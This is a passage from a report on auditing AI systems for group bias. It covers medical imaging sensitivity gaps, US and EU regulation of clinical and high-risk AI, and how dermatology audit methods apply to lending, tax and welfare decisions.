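Walston and colleagues also calculated how much an average can hide. If a model's overall sensitivity is S and a group makes up a share x of the sick patients, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

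1 − (1 − S)/x.

One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and about 47% of the patients were women. If women also made up 47% of the sick patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the sick patients, it could be zero. These are the worst cases consistent with that average, not estimates of how the product performs.

Japan discloses even less by demographic group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the country's approved radiology products. It found results by scanner manufacturer for three. One of these, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on General Electric scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

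### US rules on clinical tools

US law restricts how hospitals use such tools, even if their makers disclose little. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as software (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*). Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

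That duty would not have covered the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, because race was not one of its inputs. The general ban still applies to such a score, but the rule does not require anyone to measure errors by group or publish the results.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force, including the provision on clinical tools. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reports that the health department removed several compliance resources from its website and underwent a major reorganisation. Even so, hospitals are still subject to a federal rule on indirect sources of bias, while lenders have largely been released from theirs.

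### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The European Union has delayed its main duties for high-risk AI but has already made it easier to test for bias. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data and correct them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this and other duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list does not include choosing which tax returns to audit.

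Systems that public authorities already use must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank's existing credit model is exempt unless the bank significantly changes its design after the rules take effect.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which has applied since July 2026, lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health and religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An earlier version covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems. The current one also covers organisations that use those systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. A European bank could therefore, in principle, collect its borrowers' ethnicity for an audit, whereas an American lender would usually have to estimate it. The article does not require the organisations it newly covers to test for bias.

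It also sets strict conditions. The organisation must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not give outsiders access to the sensitive data, though it could run tests for them and send back totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy, but an agency that deleted its group labels after the first test would have to collect them again to discover a failure like the one in Amsterdam's pilot.

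National equality bodies can obtain documents that companies and agencies produce under the Act, but this does not give them the right to run a model themselves.

Medical devices may soon be exempted from most of the Act's requirements. The European Commission proposed the change in December 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. The European Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the proposal (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), but it is not yet law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that the exemptions could create new risks for patients, though its members would also lose some work because of them.

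### What to keep and what to replace

An auditor of loans or benefits can keep much of the dermatology method. The auditor should still use test cases that were not used to develop the model, and run the old and new models on the same people. Groups can also still be matched. A tax agency could use its random audits to build a test set like the Diverse Dermatology Images, with the same proportion of incorrect returns in each group.

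Auditors should also test a system wherever it will be used. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues describe a dermatology model whose gaps between groups were fairly small where it was developed but much larger at a clinic in Colombia. A lender that moves into a new region, or starts accepting people with shorter credit histories, should expect the same problem.

Lending and welfare have no direct equivalent of the biopsy, so auditors there have to use random checks or one of the weaker substitutes. Auditors of loans and taxes usually also have to estimate people's race.

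The measure of harm also has to change. Finding one more melanoma usually takes nothing from other patients, but a tax agency can conduct only a limited number of audits, so auditing one group more can mean auditing another less. A fairness audit therefore has to track the decisions made about every group as well as the errors. For loans, it also has to track the prices each group is charged.

Appeals could supply some of the missing evidence about wrong decisions. Critics cited by Tinco Aliaga and colleagues say that households in Colombia have no clear way to challenge the score that determines their access to social programmes. Where people can appeal, the results are another selective sample, because they cover only those who learned of the decision and had the time and confidence to contest it.
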